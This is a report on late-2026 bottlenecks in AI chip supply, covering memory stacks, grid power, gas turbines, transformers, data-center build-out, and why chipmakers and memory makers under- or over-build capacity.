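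Chip designers can also put less memory on each chip. Some of SK Hynix's customers are moving from 12-layer stacks to eight-layer ones. A Rubin chip with eight 12-layer stacks has 288 gigabytes of memory, and with eight-layer stacks of the same dies it would have 192. The memory now used for two chips would then be enough for three. Three chips could do 50% more arithmetic than two, but each would have less room for users' conversations.

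In the example at the start of this section, two chips with 288 gigabytes each could handle 36 conversations, while three chips with 192 gigabytes each could handle only 27. The loss would be much smaller in a large system that shares one copy of the weights. The next generation of memory should also help. If HBM4E dies hold 4 gigabytes each instead of 3, an eight-layer stack will hold 32 gigabytes, only 11% less than a 12-layer HBM4 stack.

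SK Hynix told investors that the change would not hurt its business, because customers want more stacks to build more chips. The company has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is convincing. A designer with plenty of HBM would have little reason to give up a third of it, so the change is some of the best evidence that memory was still limiting the number of AI chips in late 2026. Shorter stacks also fail less often. If each layer had a 99% chance of success, about 92% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 89% of 12-layer stacks.

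## Power, networking and the rest of the data center

Running an AI chip takes much more electricity than the chip itself draws. A rack of Nvidia's GB300s (B300s paired with general-purpose processors) uses 1,944 watts per GPU, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and other computing equipment adds about 14%. At that rate, one gigawatt runs about 450,000 GPUs, not counting cooling. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's total power use, according to an Epoch AI overview of AI energy use.

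Electricity usually reaches a data center through a high-voltage line. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers) distributes the power and cuts off faulty circuits. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat in the chips, which a cooling system has to carry outside. The chips cannot run if any of this equipment is missing.

### Connecting to the grid

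A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility, whose engineers study whether the network can carry the extra load. If it can't, the utility must first build new substations or transmission lines. The typical wait in most of the United States is about three years, according to Fortune (2025). Dominion Energy, which serves northern Virginia, the area with the most data centers in the world, said in 2024 that connecting a large data center would take one to three years longer than before, and as long as seven years in some cases. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reported that waits had reached 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas by June 2026.

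Real demand is much lower than the number of applications suggests. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, over 87% for data centers. The record demand in Texas is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the data center requests to be "phantom" demand from projects that are unlikely to be built. Applying used to be cheap, and many developers did so before they had a customer, financing or even a site. Texas now requires them to prove they control the land and pay a study fee of at least $100,000, and speculative applications have slowed.

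According to ERCOT's figures for June, requests had grown to about 474 gigawatts, but ERCOT had approved only about 9 gigawatts to draw power. The peaks recorded at the approved sites added up to about 4 gigawatts, less than half of what they had permission to use. A grid connection was no longer holding these sites back, but this does not prove that they were short of chips, because some were probably still installing equipment.

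A site can also have enough power for its first buildings but not for the rest. Oracle's Larry Ellison talked of as many as 20 buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. People involved in the project told The Information that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years.

### Gas turbines

Developers who cannot wait for the grid often generate their own power, usually from natural gas. Utilities also need new gas plants to supply data centers, so both are ordering turbines from the same few companies. The main suppliers of large turbines are GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan. The figures below come from these companies' results in July and August 2026, as reported in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026).

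| | Turbines on order | Current output | Expansion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | 3 GW shipped in the quarter | Annual capacity from 20 GW to 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW expected this year | Capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | – | Double its 2024 capacity |

A customer who orders a gas turbine from Siemens Energy waits about three years, or longer (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). GE Vernova is already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), but even that date depends on faster production. GE Vernova would have to ship about 21 gigawatts a year to deliver its 116-gigawatt backlog between mid-2026 and the end of 2031, compared with 12 gigawatts a year at its second-quarter pace.

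The backlog is growing quickly. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 gigawatts under contract in the third quarter of 2025 and now expects at least 130 by the end of 2026. Its average price per kilowatt should be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on the company's third-quarter results.

Data centers are only one cause of the wait. They make up about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers, although their share of the gigawatts could differ. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said data centers and the American market had taken so much capacity that many other buyers had put off their decisions. If AI demand weakened, some of those buyers would probably come back, so the wait might not shorten much.

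Gas turbine manufacturers are cautious about expanding for a boom that may not last. An analyst at BNP Paribas said GE Vernova's move to 30 gigawatts would depend on firm orders, and Mitsubishi's chief financial officer said that doubling capacity did not mean the company was immediately seeking twice as many orders. Smaller suppliers are taking advantage of the shortage. Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of U.S. turbine orders.

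### A campus without a pipeline

A turbine also needs fuel and an air-pollution permit. Problems with both have delayed a campus in New Mexico that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle as part of Stargate. The developers planned two gas plants and applied for permits that would limit each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions to just below 250 tons a year, the threshold for a much stricter review. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The state received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and moved its decision from April to July 2026.

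Oracle gave up on the turbines in April and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy instead, which would emit about 37 tons a year. Fuel cells also run on gas, and the pipeline to supply the campus has not been built. The campus needs 400,000 dekatherms a day, enough to generate about 2.4 gigawatts at 50% efficiency. New Mexico's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review instead of granting the quick approval the pipeline company wanted.

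Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the first power from 2027 to 2029. Oracle told investors in June that it would still deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027, but it is hard to see how the company could do so without gas. The campus's 2.4 gigawatts could run about a million GB300s, not counting the power needed for cooling, so a two-year delay matters even in a national total.

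### Transformers and switchgear

Large transformers are mostly built to order. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have filled their main production lines for the next three to four years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Most other critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to deliver.

A single small component can delay an entire transformer. Many large transformers have a tap changer, which adjusts the voltage while the power stays on, and bushings, which insulate the conductors where they pass through a metal casing. The German company Reinhausen quotes delivery times of three to five years for its tap-changer bushings. A transformer maker that lacks this part cannot deliver faster by adding workers and floor space.

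New factories take two to three years to open. Hitachi Energy announced one in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova is buying Trench, which makes components for high-voltage networks, for a reported $9 billion. The purchase would give GE Vernova more control over its supply of parts but would not by itself increase the world's supply.

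Buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, which favors large companies. The hyperscalers now order transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. Some American companies also buy from Chinese manufacturers, and Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from China's Sieyuan. Newer developers have fewer options. In 2025, an OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

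### Cooling, cables and ordinary processors

A data center's shell can go up much faster than the equipment inside it can be installed. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to finish the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey data center for the neocloud Nebius in four months. Late deliveries added two months, and then the cooling and electrical installation took longer than expected. Satellite images from mid-December showed workers still installing chillers for the second half of the building. Nebius ended the year with about 25 megawatts instead of the 100 it had promised. The missing power could have run up to 34,000 GB300s. The work eventually took 10–11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still call very fast for the industry.

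They also expect one type of cooling equipment to become the next major bottleneck, but have not said publicly which. Construction workers are scarce too. Executives at OpenAI's building sites reported a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters, according to Tom's Hardware.

Thousands of chips in a data center have to exchange data while they train or run a model. Copper cables work well within a rack, but at the speeds required, data traveling longer distances has to be sent as light through optical fiber. A laser at one end produces the light, and a detector at the other turns it back into an electrical signal. The lasers are usually made from compounds such as indium phosphide instead of silicon, so TSMC cannot increase their supply by allocating more N3 wafers to them.

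Each server also has a circuit board made of copper, resin and glass fiber, and small chips that control its power. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at about one volt needs a current of about 1,000 amps. The power-control chips must handle large currents but do not need the tiny circuits of a GPU, so manufacturers generally make them in older fabs. New fabs for advanced processors therefore do not increase the supply of power-control chips.

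The general-purpose processors that agents rely on compete with AI chips for manufacturing inputs more directly than lasers or power-control chips do. Nvidia's Vera needs both N3 wafers and DRAM, so buying more Veras for agents worsens two of the shortages that limit GPU supply.

### From delivery to operation

Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running between six weeks and six months after the chip company records the sale, with a middle estimate of about three months. The chip may first go to a server manufacturer, so this delay includes assembly and shipping as well as installation. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, once said installation took about three months, but by late 2025 had shortened that to "within weeks".

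Epoch acknowledges that there is little detailed evidence beyond such statements. The delay also varies a lot. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 had to wait months because the racks had heating problems, even though the servers had already arrived. More chips or electricity would not have shortened that wait.

Even a normal delay leaves many chips idle when a company is buying quickly. Epoch estimates that Meta's stock of AI chips grew from about 830,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 2.3 million a year later. If the stock grew steadily at that rate, a three-month delay would leave about 23% of it not yet running at any time. Epoch's own model gives 26%, with a plausible range of 9% to 38%. A warehouse full of new chips is therefore not good evidence of a power shortage unless the chips stay there much longer than usual.

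Epoch also argues that a lasting shortage of buildings or power would eventually reduce chip sales, because customers would stop paying for chips they could not use. Chip sales are therefore a reasonable test for such a shortage over a year or two, but they are less useful over a few months, since customers who fear a chip shortage may buy chips early and store them.

### Chips or power?

In January 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts that chips were holding back AI data centers more than power was. He had asked a cloud company that buys from one of TSMC's customers, and it said it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes the cloud company's message as "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Wei said TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and had found no problem so far.

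The cloud company wanted more chips, so it had a reason to tell Wei that everything else was ready. It also started planning in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed, presumably for general growth in cloud computing. An established hyperscaler could use those sites and connections for AI, a head start that OpenAI and the neoclouds didn't have.

Some data centers could not get enough power. In November 2025, Fortune reported that data centers in Santa Clara, Nvidia's home city, were empty because the grid could not supply them. Amazon had complained that an Oregon utility was not providing enough power for four of its data centers, so even a hyperscaler could face a local shortage.

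The claim, widely reported in April, that half of the American capacity planned for 2026 would be late or canceled is much weaker. It was based on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 gigawatts to open that year but found only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that for themselves, and that most of the supposedly delayed projects were early announcements that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026.

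SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and lease out. The forecast could be stable and still be wrong, and SemiAnalysis sells this data. But it tracks individual sites through permits and satellite images, which is a better method than adding up figures from press releases.

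A separate satellite analysis found possible delays at 40% of AI data center sites. Oracle and SB Energy, which are building several of them for OpenAI, told the *Financial Times* that their projects were on schedule. Oracle's New Mexico campus is a reason for some skepticism about its assurance. Developers had expected the Abilene campus to reach 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. In late May, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had about 510,000 H100-equivalents, half of what it projected for November. That suggests a delay of a few months rather than a cancellation.

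High rents for AI chips cannot settle the dispute, because a shortage of either chips or power would reduce the number of chips available to rent. SK Hynix's customers provided better evidence later in the year, when they accepted shorter memory stacks in order to build more chips. They would have had little reason to do so if large numbers of chips were already waiting for electricity. SK Hynix's forecast that cloud companies' secured power would more than double in 2027 also suggests that power was not the main constraint.

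However, Microsoft cut its spending in October and blamed late deliveries of capacity. This suggests delays in construction or power, at least among Microsoft's suppliers, but the cut was less than 1% of the hyperscalers' combined spending plans for the year.

Across the United States, chips and memory were probably the tighter limit in 2026, while power was the limit in places such as Santa Clara and northern Virginia. The early months of 2025 are harder to classify because of the faulty GB200 racks. Power could become the main national limit from about 2028. TSMC's new N3 fabs will be increasing output by then, but a developer who orders a large turbine in December 2026 may not receive it until late 2029 or 2031. Hyperscalers that reserved equipment early should be better placed than companies that start looking for power once they have the chips.

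### How fast the largest sites are growing

The largest data centers have grown quickly despite power shortages. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The table shows some of the record holders.

| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
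| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,100,000 |

The projection for Colossus 2 seems to have been accurate. In September, Epoch estimated that the two Colossus sites together had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 accounts for about 280,000 of them, which leaves about 1.1 million for Colossus 2.

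The record for power at one site has doubled more slowly, about every ten months. At these rates, the computing record grows 3.3-fold in a year and the power record 2.3-fold, so computing per watt at the record sites has improved by roughly 40% a year. Newer chips explain much of this improvement. By Epoch's figures, a gigawatt of H100s provides about 690,000 H100-equivalents, while a gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.2 million. A company with a fixed grid connection can therefore add computing capacity by replacing old chips, if it can get new ones.

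The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a data center can take more than four years, but they count from the land purchase, and much of the planning and permitting happens before construction begins. Epoch AI normally assumes that fitting out the interior and installing the racks takes 150 days after the roof is finished, or longer if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is missing.

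The projects on Epoch's list in June 2026 imply somewhat slower growth. The largest, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Measured from Colossus 2 in mid-2026, capacity would double about every ten months instead of seven. This fits Epoch AI's 2025 prediction that longer lead times would slow the growth of computing. But the list was not final. By September, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to grow to 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027, and a company that started another site in mid-2026 could still open it before Hyperion reaches its planned size.

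## Why shortages are hard to foresee

A new fab takes two to three years to build, so a chipmaker that wants one running in mid-2029 has to commit to it around now, in December 2026. It also has to guess how many chips its customers will want when the fab opens. Demand for AI computing has been growing so fast that a small error in the estimated growth rate becomes a large error in the number of chips. A rough guess would be enough if demand grew by only a few percent a year.

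### Growth over a long lead time

If demand grows by a fraction g each year, after t years it will be (1 + g)^t times today's level. The table shows this multiple for three growth rates and three lead times. Turning a new wafer into a finished AI chip takes roughly six months, and building a fab typically takes 2.5 years. TSMC says it needs at least five years to develop a new generation of technology and bring it to high-volume production.

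| Growth per year | After 6 months | After 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 3.8 | 14 |
| 100% | 1.4 | 5.7 | 32 |

Suppose a chipmaker expects demand to grow 40% a year and builds for that, but demand grows 70% a year. After two and a half years, it can supply only 62% of what its customers want. If it instead builds for 70% and demand grows 40%, 38% of its capacity stands idle. Over six months, underestimating growth by the same amount would leave it only 9% short.

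The largest cloud companies' capital spending rose 84% in a year, although higher memory prices explain some of the increase. TSMC's total capacity, by contrast, has historically grown by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage each year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). That figure includes older factories, and TSMC's advanced capacity has grown faster.

TSMC has sharply revised its forecast for AI accelerator revenue. In 2025 it expected growth of around 45% a year between 2024 and 2029. It raised this to the mid-to-high fifties in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Over five years, revenue would grow 6.4-fold at 45% a year and 9.5-fold at, for example, 57%, so the revision increased the implied revenue for 2029 by about half. In July, C.C. Wei told analysts that growth was now stronger than that, but he would not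 give a number because it kept increasing.

### Why a supplier may plan to fall short

A supplier with an excellent forecast may still choose to build less than customers are likely to want. The newsvendor rule explains why. It takes its name from a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are a loss, but so is the profit from customers who find none left. The seller should stock up to this percentile of forecast demand:

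percentile = cost of falling short ÷ (cost of falling short + cost of excess)

If an idle unit of capacity costs a supplier three times the profit it loses on a missing one, the best capacity to build is the 25th percentile of forecast demand, since 1 ÷ (1 + 3) is 25%. At that point, the next unit has a 75% chance of earning a profit of 1 and a 25% chance of causing a loss of 3. The expected gain and loss are equal, so the supplier has no reason to build more.

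A customer may have the opposite costs. A cloud company that loses three times as much from a missing chip as from an idle one would want its supplier to build to the 75th percentile of forecast demand.

Suppose a supplier and its customer agree that demand in 2029 is equally likely to be anything between 100,000 and 200,000 wafers a month. Given its costs, the supplier builds capacity for 125,000, while the customer wishes it had built 175,000. The supplier therefore expects to fall short three times out of four. If demand turns out to be 150,000, the middle of the forecast, the customer gets a sixth less than it wants even though neither company forecast badly.

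### The "TSMC brake"

Ben Thompson made a similar argument about TSMC in his newsletter Stratechery in January 2026. He called the company a brake on the AI boom because its capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just as hyperscalers began to spend heavily after the release of ChatGPT. The figures below for 2021–2024 follow from totals TSMC gave that month, and the 2027 estimates come from analysts quoted by 张.

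| Year | TSMC's capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | about $33 billion a year |
| 2023–2024 | about $30 billion a year |
| 2025 | $41 billion |
| 2026, plan in January | $52–56 billion |
| 2026, plan since July | $60–64 billion |
| 2027, analysts' estimates | $75–90 billion |

Fabs take years to build, so Thompson blamed the low spending of 2023 and 2024 for the shortage two years later. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. He was planning for 2028 and 2029.

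Thompson accepts that TSMC is behaving rationally. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and machines, so they don't fall when orders do. Wei told analysts he was "very nervous" about the investment and that getting it wrong would be "a big disaster". But Thompson argues that TSMC's caution passes the risk to the hyperscalers, which lose revenue when they cannot get chips. Lost revenue is harder to see than an empty fab, and he thinks it could eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

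TSMC's profits seem at first to contradict this account. An N3 wafer sells for about $20,000. At the company's overall gross margin of 66%, TSMC spends $6,800 on the wafer and earns $13,200. Even if TSMC had to pay the full $6,800 for a wafer it didn't make, under the newsvendor rule it should build enough capacity to meet the 66th percentile of its demand forecast, well above the median.

The answer changes if customers have no other supplier. If five of every six orders TSMC cannot fill come back later, the profit it loses on a missing wafer averages only $2,200, and the rule gives the 24th percentile. A glut would also lower the price of every wafer TSMC sells, which is another reason to build less. Thompson therefore thinks that pleading with TSMC is useless and that it will invest more only if it fears losing customers to Samsung or Intel.

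TSMC has a reasonable defense for underestimating the growth of AI. Its revenue fell by almost 9% in 2023 as the pandemic boom in electronics ended. In July of that year, Wei said AI processors made up about 6% of revenue and that their sales would grow by nearly 50% a year, reaching a low-teens percentage of revenue within five years. That was an ambitious forecast for a company with shrinking sales, but AI accelerators had already reached a high-teens percentage by 2025.

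More fabs would not have prevented the first shortages either, because packaging and then memory limited supply in 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity more than fourfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, while its total capital spending grew by about a third. Thompson's argument is much stronger for 2026, when N3 wafers became scarce, because a fab begun in 2023 or early 2024 could have been making them by then. TSMC's restraint is easy to defend in 2023 but harder in 2024, when its AI customers were already short of packaging and its spending fell again.

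Since January, TSMC has raised the midpoint of its 2026 spending plan from about 32% above its 2025 spending to about 50% above. Some of the increase buys no extra capacity because, according to Wei, machine prices have also risen. Adding capacity for N2 wafers also costs substantially more than adding the same capacity for N3.

Competition may be having some of the effect that Thompson hoped for. In October, Wei said TSMC did not intend to leave business opportunities to others. But investors were less enthusiastic. TSMC's shares fell after it raised its capital budget in July, and analysts cut their forecasts of its free cash flow, according to S&P Global (2026). In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth again but left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Equipment was already in tight supply,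 so a larger budget that late in the year might have bought very little.

### Memory makers and past gluts

Memory makers have even more reason to be cautious. DRAM chips from different companies are largely interchangeable, so when there are too many, prices collapse for everyone. Patel and colleagues found that past memory booms usually peaked and turned into slumps within one or two years.

The DRAM boom of 1993 began when Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8, while PC sales were also growing at a double-digit rate. Memory makers had invested little after a long slump in the late 1980s, and for two years they could not meet demand even with most fabs running at full capacity. Gross margins at the leading companies rose well above 50%. The industry then announced about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996, just as the shortage was turning into a glut, and prices fell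 by more than 60%.

About 20 companies made DRAM in significant quantities then, and three or four do now. Most of the others left the business or went bankrupt in later slumps. Once a company has paid for a fab, it loses less by running it than by closing it, as long as memory sells for more than the cost of making another chip. Production therefore stays high for a while after demand weakens. Companies also finish switching to the denser processes they began adopting during the boom, which adds more supply.

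In a bad slump, memory fabs may run at only 50% of capacity, compared with about 95% in a boom. The cost per chip of the buildings and machines then nearly doubles while prices fall.

The slump of 2018–2019 left memory makers reluctant to build when demand surged during the pandemic. Another slump followed in 2023, when SK Hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. The timing was bad for AI companies, because memory makers would have had to start building new fabs for 2026 in 2023 or early 2024, when they had recently been losing money.

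Restraint is also easier for three companies than for 20. Each of the 20 could gain customers by expanding, even though the whole industry would suffer if they all did. Three companies can watch one another's construction plans closely, and each knows that its own new fab will noticeably lower the price. The industry is therefore less likely to overbuild than it was in 1995, but shortages may last longer.

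### Orders that exaggerate demand

During a shortage, customers have a reason to ask for more than they need, which makes it hard to forecast demand by asking them what they want. Suppose customers need 100 units and suppliers can make only 80, which they divide in proportion to orders. A customer that orders what it needs receives 80% of it, so it orders 25% more next time. If every customer does this, nobody receives more than before. Total orders can climb to 125, then 156, then 195, even though need and supply have not changed.

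When the suppliers expand to 100 units, customers cancel what they don't need and orders fall by almost half. A supplier that treated the original orders as real demand would have started building nearly twice the necessary capacity. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analyzed this behavior as a "rationing game", one of several reasons why orders fluctuate more than sales to final customers.

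According to Patel and colleagues, when buyers were double and triple ordering during the pandemic, large ones asked for years' worth of memory, and DRAM makers could no longer tell panic buying from real demand.

Total orders can exceed demand even if nobody duplicates an order. Wei said in July that he believed every customer told him the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". For example, if three chip designers each honestly expect to win half of the same market and order accordingly, together they order 150% of what the market needs.

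TSMC therefore checks demand in other ways. It speaks directly to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, looks at their finances, and has sent staff to inspect data center construction and power supplies in the United States. Wei says TSMC does this to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

These checks are useful for the next year or two, because a cleared site with a power connection is much harder to exaggerate than an order. But a fab that TSMC starts today will supply data centers that mostly don't exist yet, so TSMC still has to rely on what customers say they will need in 2029.

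### Parts that nobody was watching

Relieving one shortage can create another because a shortage of one part hides demand for the others. Suppose customers want 12 million AI chips but there is packaging for only 8 million. They order processor wafers for only 8 million chips, so the foundry doesn't see the rest of the demand. When packaging capacity rises to 12 million, wafer orders jump by 50%. To meet them, the foundry would have needed to start preparing two or three years earlier, when its order book looked normal.

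A forecaster has to predict the supply of every part, not just the largest or most advanced ones, to know which will run out. In July, Wei said that TSMC was spending more on chip-testing machines because they had become scarce, and he seemed surprised. He also reported a shortage of power-management chips. Foundries make these chips with processes as old as 180 nanometers, introduced around the turn of the century, and most other products made with such old processes were not in short supply.

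A chip designer knows its own suppliers but often knows much less about their suppliers. It might buy substrates from two companies to be safe without realizing how heavily both depend on the same source of insulating film. The Japanese food company Ajinomoto makes most of the world's supply of this film, ABF, and a shortage of it would affect nearly every substrate maker at once.

Small suppliers also find it hard to judge AI demand. A company that makes a component for transformers or test machines receives orders from equipment makers and may never speak to a hyperscaler. Its product might be a tiny fraction of a data center's cost, so customers would gladly pay double for it in an emergency. But the supplier has little reason to build a new factory unless customers tell it this years in advance.

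### The forecasting record

Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI demand. In January, TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%. It raised that forecast to slightly more than 40% in July and about 44% in October. If the last forecast is right, sales will be about 11% higher than the company expected at the start of the year. New fabs could contribute almost nothing to this increase, so most of it must have come from existing ones, through higher output, a shift toward more expensive wafers and perhaps higher prices. Those fabs evidently had more room for growth than TSMC had allowed for. Wei admitted in January that the company's forecasts tended to be conservative.

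Memory forecasts also underestimated the shortage. At the start of 2026, many people in the industry expected it to ease, according to IDC. New fabs were opening, consumers were buying less, and AI construction seemed likely to level off eventually. By June the shortage had worsened.

IDC's forecasts for smartphone shipments were too high. In December 2025, the firm expected shipments to fall by 0.9% in 2026. By mid-January, the bank Macquarie already expected an 11.6% fall, according to Longport. In February, IDC cut its forecast to a 12.9% fall, and by November to 16.7%, as reported in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). The difference between IDC's first and last forecasts is about 200 million phones.

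The two sets of errors are connected. AI companies bought more memory than forecasters expected, which made phones more expensive and reduced sales. To predict 2026 phone sales, IDC therefore needed an accurate forecast of how much memory AI servers would use. Chipmakers that had planned their capacity around the original phone forecast then had to revise their plans too.

Long-range forecasts are even less certain. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how large a training run could be in 2030, given limits on power, chips, data and the time data takes to move between chips. It concluded that companies could probably train a model with about 10,000 times as much computation as was used for GPT-4. It also estimated that manufacturers could supply around 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

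The highest of these numbers is 20 times the lowest. Over six years, this equals the difference between doubling every year and growing 3.3-fold a year, although part of the range comes from uncertainty about how companies will divide chips between training and other uses. A range this wide reflects real uncertainty, but it gives a manufacturer little help in deciding how many factories to build.

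The study did correctly identify advanced packaging and HBM as the main obstacles to making more AI chips in 2024, and they still were in 2025. It also projected that power would be the tightest of the four limits it examined by 2030. Nothing so far contradicts that projection, even though chips and memory were probably scarcer than power in 2026.

Forecasters tend to guess too low while a boom is accelerating and too high when it ends, so this record doesn't show that demand will always exceed forecasts. The companies that announced 50 memory fabs in 1995 and 1996 had also just seen demand exceed expectations.

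### When will the memory shortage end?

Gerry Chen, chief executive of Taiwanese memory company Team Group, said in November that memory supply would not meet demand until the second half of 2028 at the earliest. He expected the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and warned that "even money can't buy goods". SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. IDC predicts that some important kinds of memory will remain scarce beyond 2027.

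Others think the shortage could end sooner or turn into a glut. Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and points out that memory booms have always ended when such supply arrived. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors had similar worries in July, when a long rise in memory stocks stalled. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), a CSIS analysis, also raises the risk of overcapacity.

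These forecasters disagree mainly about demand in 2028. They do not seem to disagree much about supply, because it is fairly easy to see which fabs are under construction. IDC argues that memory is no longer a cyclical commodity, since each new use of AI adds to a permanent base of demand. That may be true, but PCs, smartphones and cloud computing also created lasting demand for memory, and each boom still ended in a glut because supply grew faster.

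SK Hynix benefits when customers believe the shortage will last, because they are more willing to sign long contracts. Team Group's position is more complicated because it sells memory products at rising prices but also has to buy chips. Chen says that the company's suppliers do not deliver enough under its contracts, so it pays 30–50% more for the rest on the open market. This is good evidence of a shortage in 2026 but weak evidence about 2028.

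Supply could plausibly match demand in late 2027 or 2028 if AI spending slows. If spending keeps growing by 50% or more a year, the new fabs will probably not be enough.

### How a glut could begin

A glut could begin even before new fabs open if the companies buying AI chips can no longer borrow. The Culled Criterion's *The AI Shortage That Could Become a Glut*, an AI-assisted news article from November 30, argues that the shortage may end this way. It reports that lenders are demanding higher returns from neoclouds, which often borrow to buy chips and repay the loans by renting the chips out.

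A rough example shows how sensitive neoclouds are to rental prices. At $3.6 million for a rack of 72 GPUs, each GPU costs $50,000, including its share of the other equipment. Suppose a neocloud borrows $40,000 of this at 10% interest and repays it over four years, at about $12,600 a year. If it rents out the GPU for $3 an hour, 80% of the time, it earns about $21,000 a year. After spending, say, $7,000 on electricity, buildings and staff, it has $14,000 left, which is enough to pay the lender.

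If the rent falls to $2.50 an hour, income drops to $17,500, which leaves the company with $10,500 and unable to make its payments. A 17% fall in rent is enough to turn a safe loan into a bad one. Higher interest rates have a smaller effect. At 14%, the yearly payment would be about $13,700, which the company could just afford at the original rent.

Lenders could refuse to finance the next purchase, and orders for new chips could then fall within months. The factories would remain, and the chips and memory already in production would still arrive. The Culled Criterion puts Nvidia's obligations to its suppliers at about $390 billion, so Nvidia might have to keep buying parts after some of its customers stopped buying chips.

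A few bankruptcies among neoclouds would not necessarily cause a serious glut. Their chips would still work, and an AI lab that needed computing power could rent them from a new owner, probably for less. Hyperscalers are much larger buyers and can pay for most of their chips from their own income, so a serious glut would probably require them to cut spending too. They might, because they have much less cash left after capital spending than they did a year ago, and the AI labs that rent from them have to keep raising money.

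Worried investors drove Asian chip stocks down sharply in October, according to 박. TSMC responded that it had seen no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. On November 23, a senior TSMC executive repeated that short-term fluctuations had not changed the industry's growth trend, according to DIGITIMES. TSMC probably knows more about chip orders than anyone else, but a credit problem could hurt the neoclouds before it affected those orders.

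A glut would help AI labs at first, because they could rent more computing for the same money. But chipmakers would cut their investment, as they did in earlier slumps. If demand then recovered, there would be too few fabs again two or three years later.

### What deposits and long contracts change

Deposits and take-or-pay contracts encourage suppliers to build more by moving part of the risk to customers. In the earlier example, an idle unit of capacity cost the supplier three times the profit it lost on each unit it was short. If customers agree to pay two-thirds of the cost of idle capacity, the supplier's remaining cost per idle unit equals that lost profit, and it builds to the 50th percentile instead of the 25th, which raises capacity from 125,000 to 150,000 wafers a month.

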